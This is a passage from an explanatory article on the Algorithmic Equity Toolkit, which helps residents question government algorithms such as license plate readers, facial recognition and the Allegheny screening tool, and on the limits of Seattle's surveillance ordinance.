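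These ordinances can miss the algorithm inside a device. In earlier research, Katell and colleagues found that the Seattle staff who carried out the ordinance didn't regard any of the listed technologies as algorithmic, although several used machine learning to read text or recognize faces. Staff focused on privacy and on what data the devices collected. A report could therefore meet the ordinance's requirements without stating how often a license plate reader misreads a plate. An ordinance limited to surveillance may also leave out a housing score, which uses records the government already has.

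The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is meant to help residents ask about such things. It includes a flowchart for working out whether a government technology contains an algorithm, a list of questions for officials, and an interactive demonstration of how facial recognition goes wrong. Some questions cover technical failures, such as a plate reader misreading a plate and leading police to stop the wrong driver. Others cover discrimination that can occur even when the technology works as designed, such as police using an accurate plate reader only in Black neighborhoods.

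Someone at a hearing on the Allegheny tool could ask the same two questions: how often does it give a low score to a person who later comes to harm, and whom does it disadvantage even when it predicts correctly? The county would have to provide a figure to answer the first. Answering the second would involve examining the tool's weights and the fall in women's share of the top scores after the 2025 update.

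Katell and colleagues first planned the toolkit for government employees, but a civil rights organization persuaded them that community groups needed it more. When the researchers tested drafts, data scientists wanted precise descriptions of methods such as clustering and classification, while community members found that language overwhelming. The team kept revising the drafts to satisfy both groups. It also had its own view of the technology and wanted residents to ask whether a city should use facial recognition at all, even if it worked perfectly.

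The project produced a set of questions, but Katell and colleagues don't report testing whether officials answer them better than the questions residents already ask. At an ordinary city hearing, an official can often thank the speaker without answering. The toolkit would probably be most useful where the law requires a written reply, because a question such as "What is the false-positive rate, and for whom?" is difficult to answer with a general statement about fairness.
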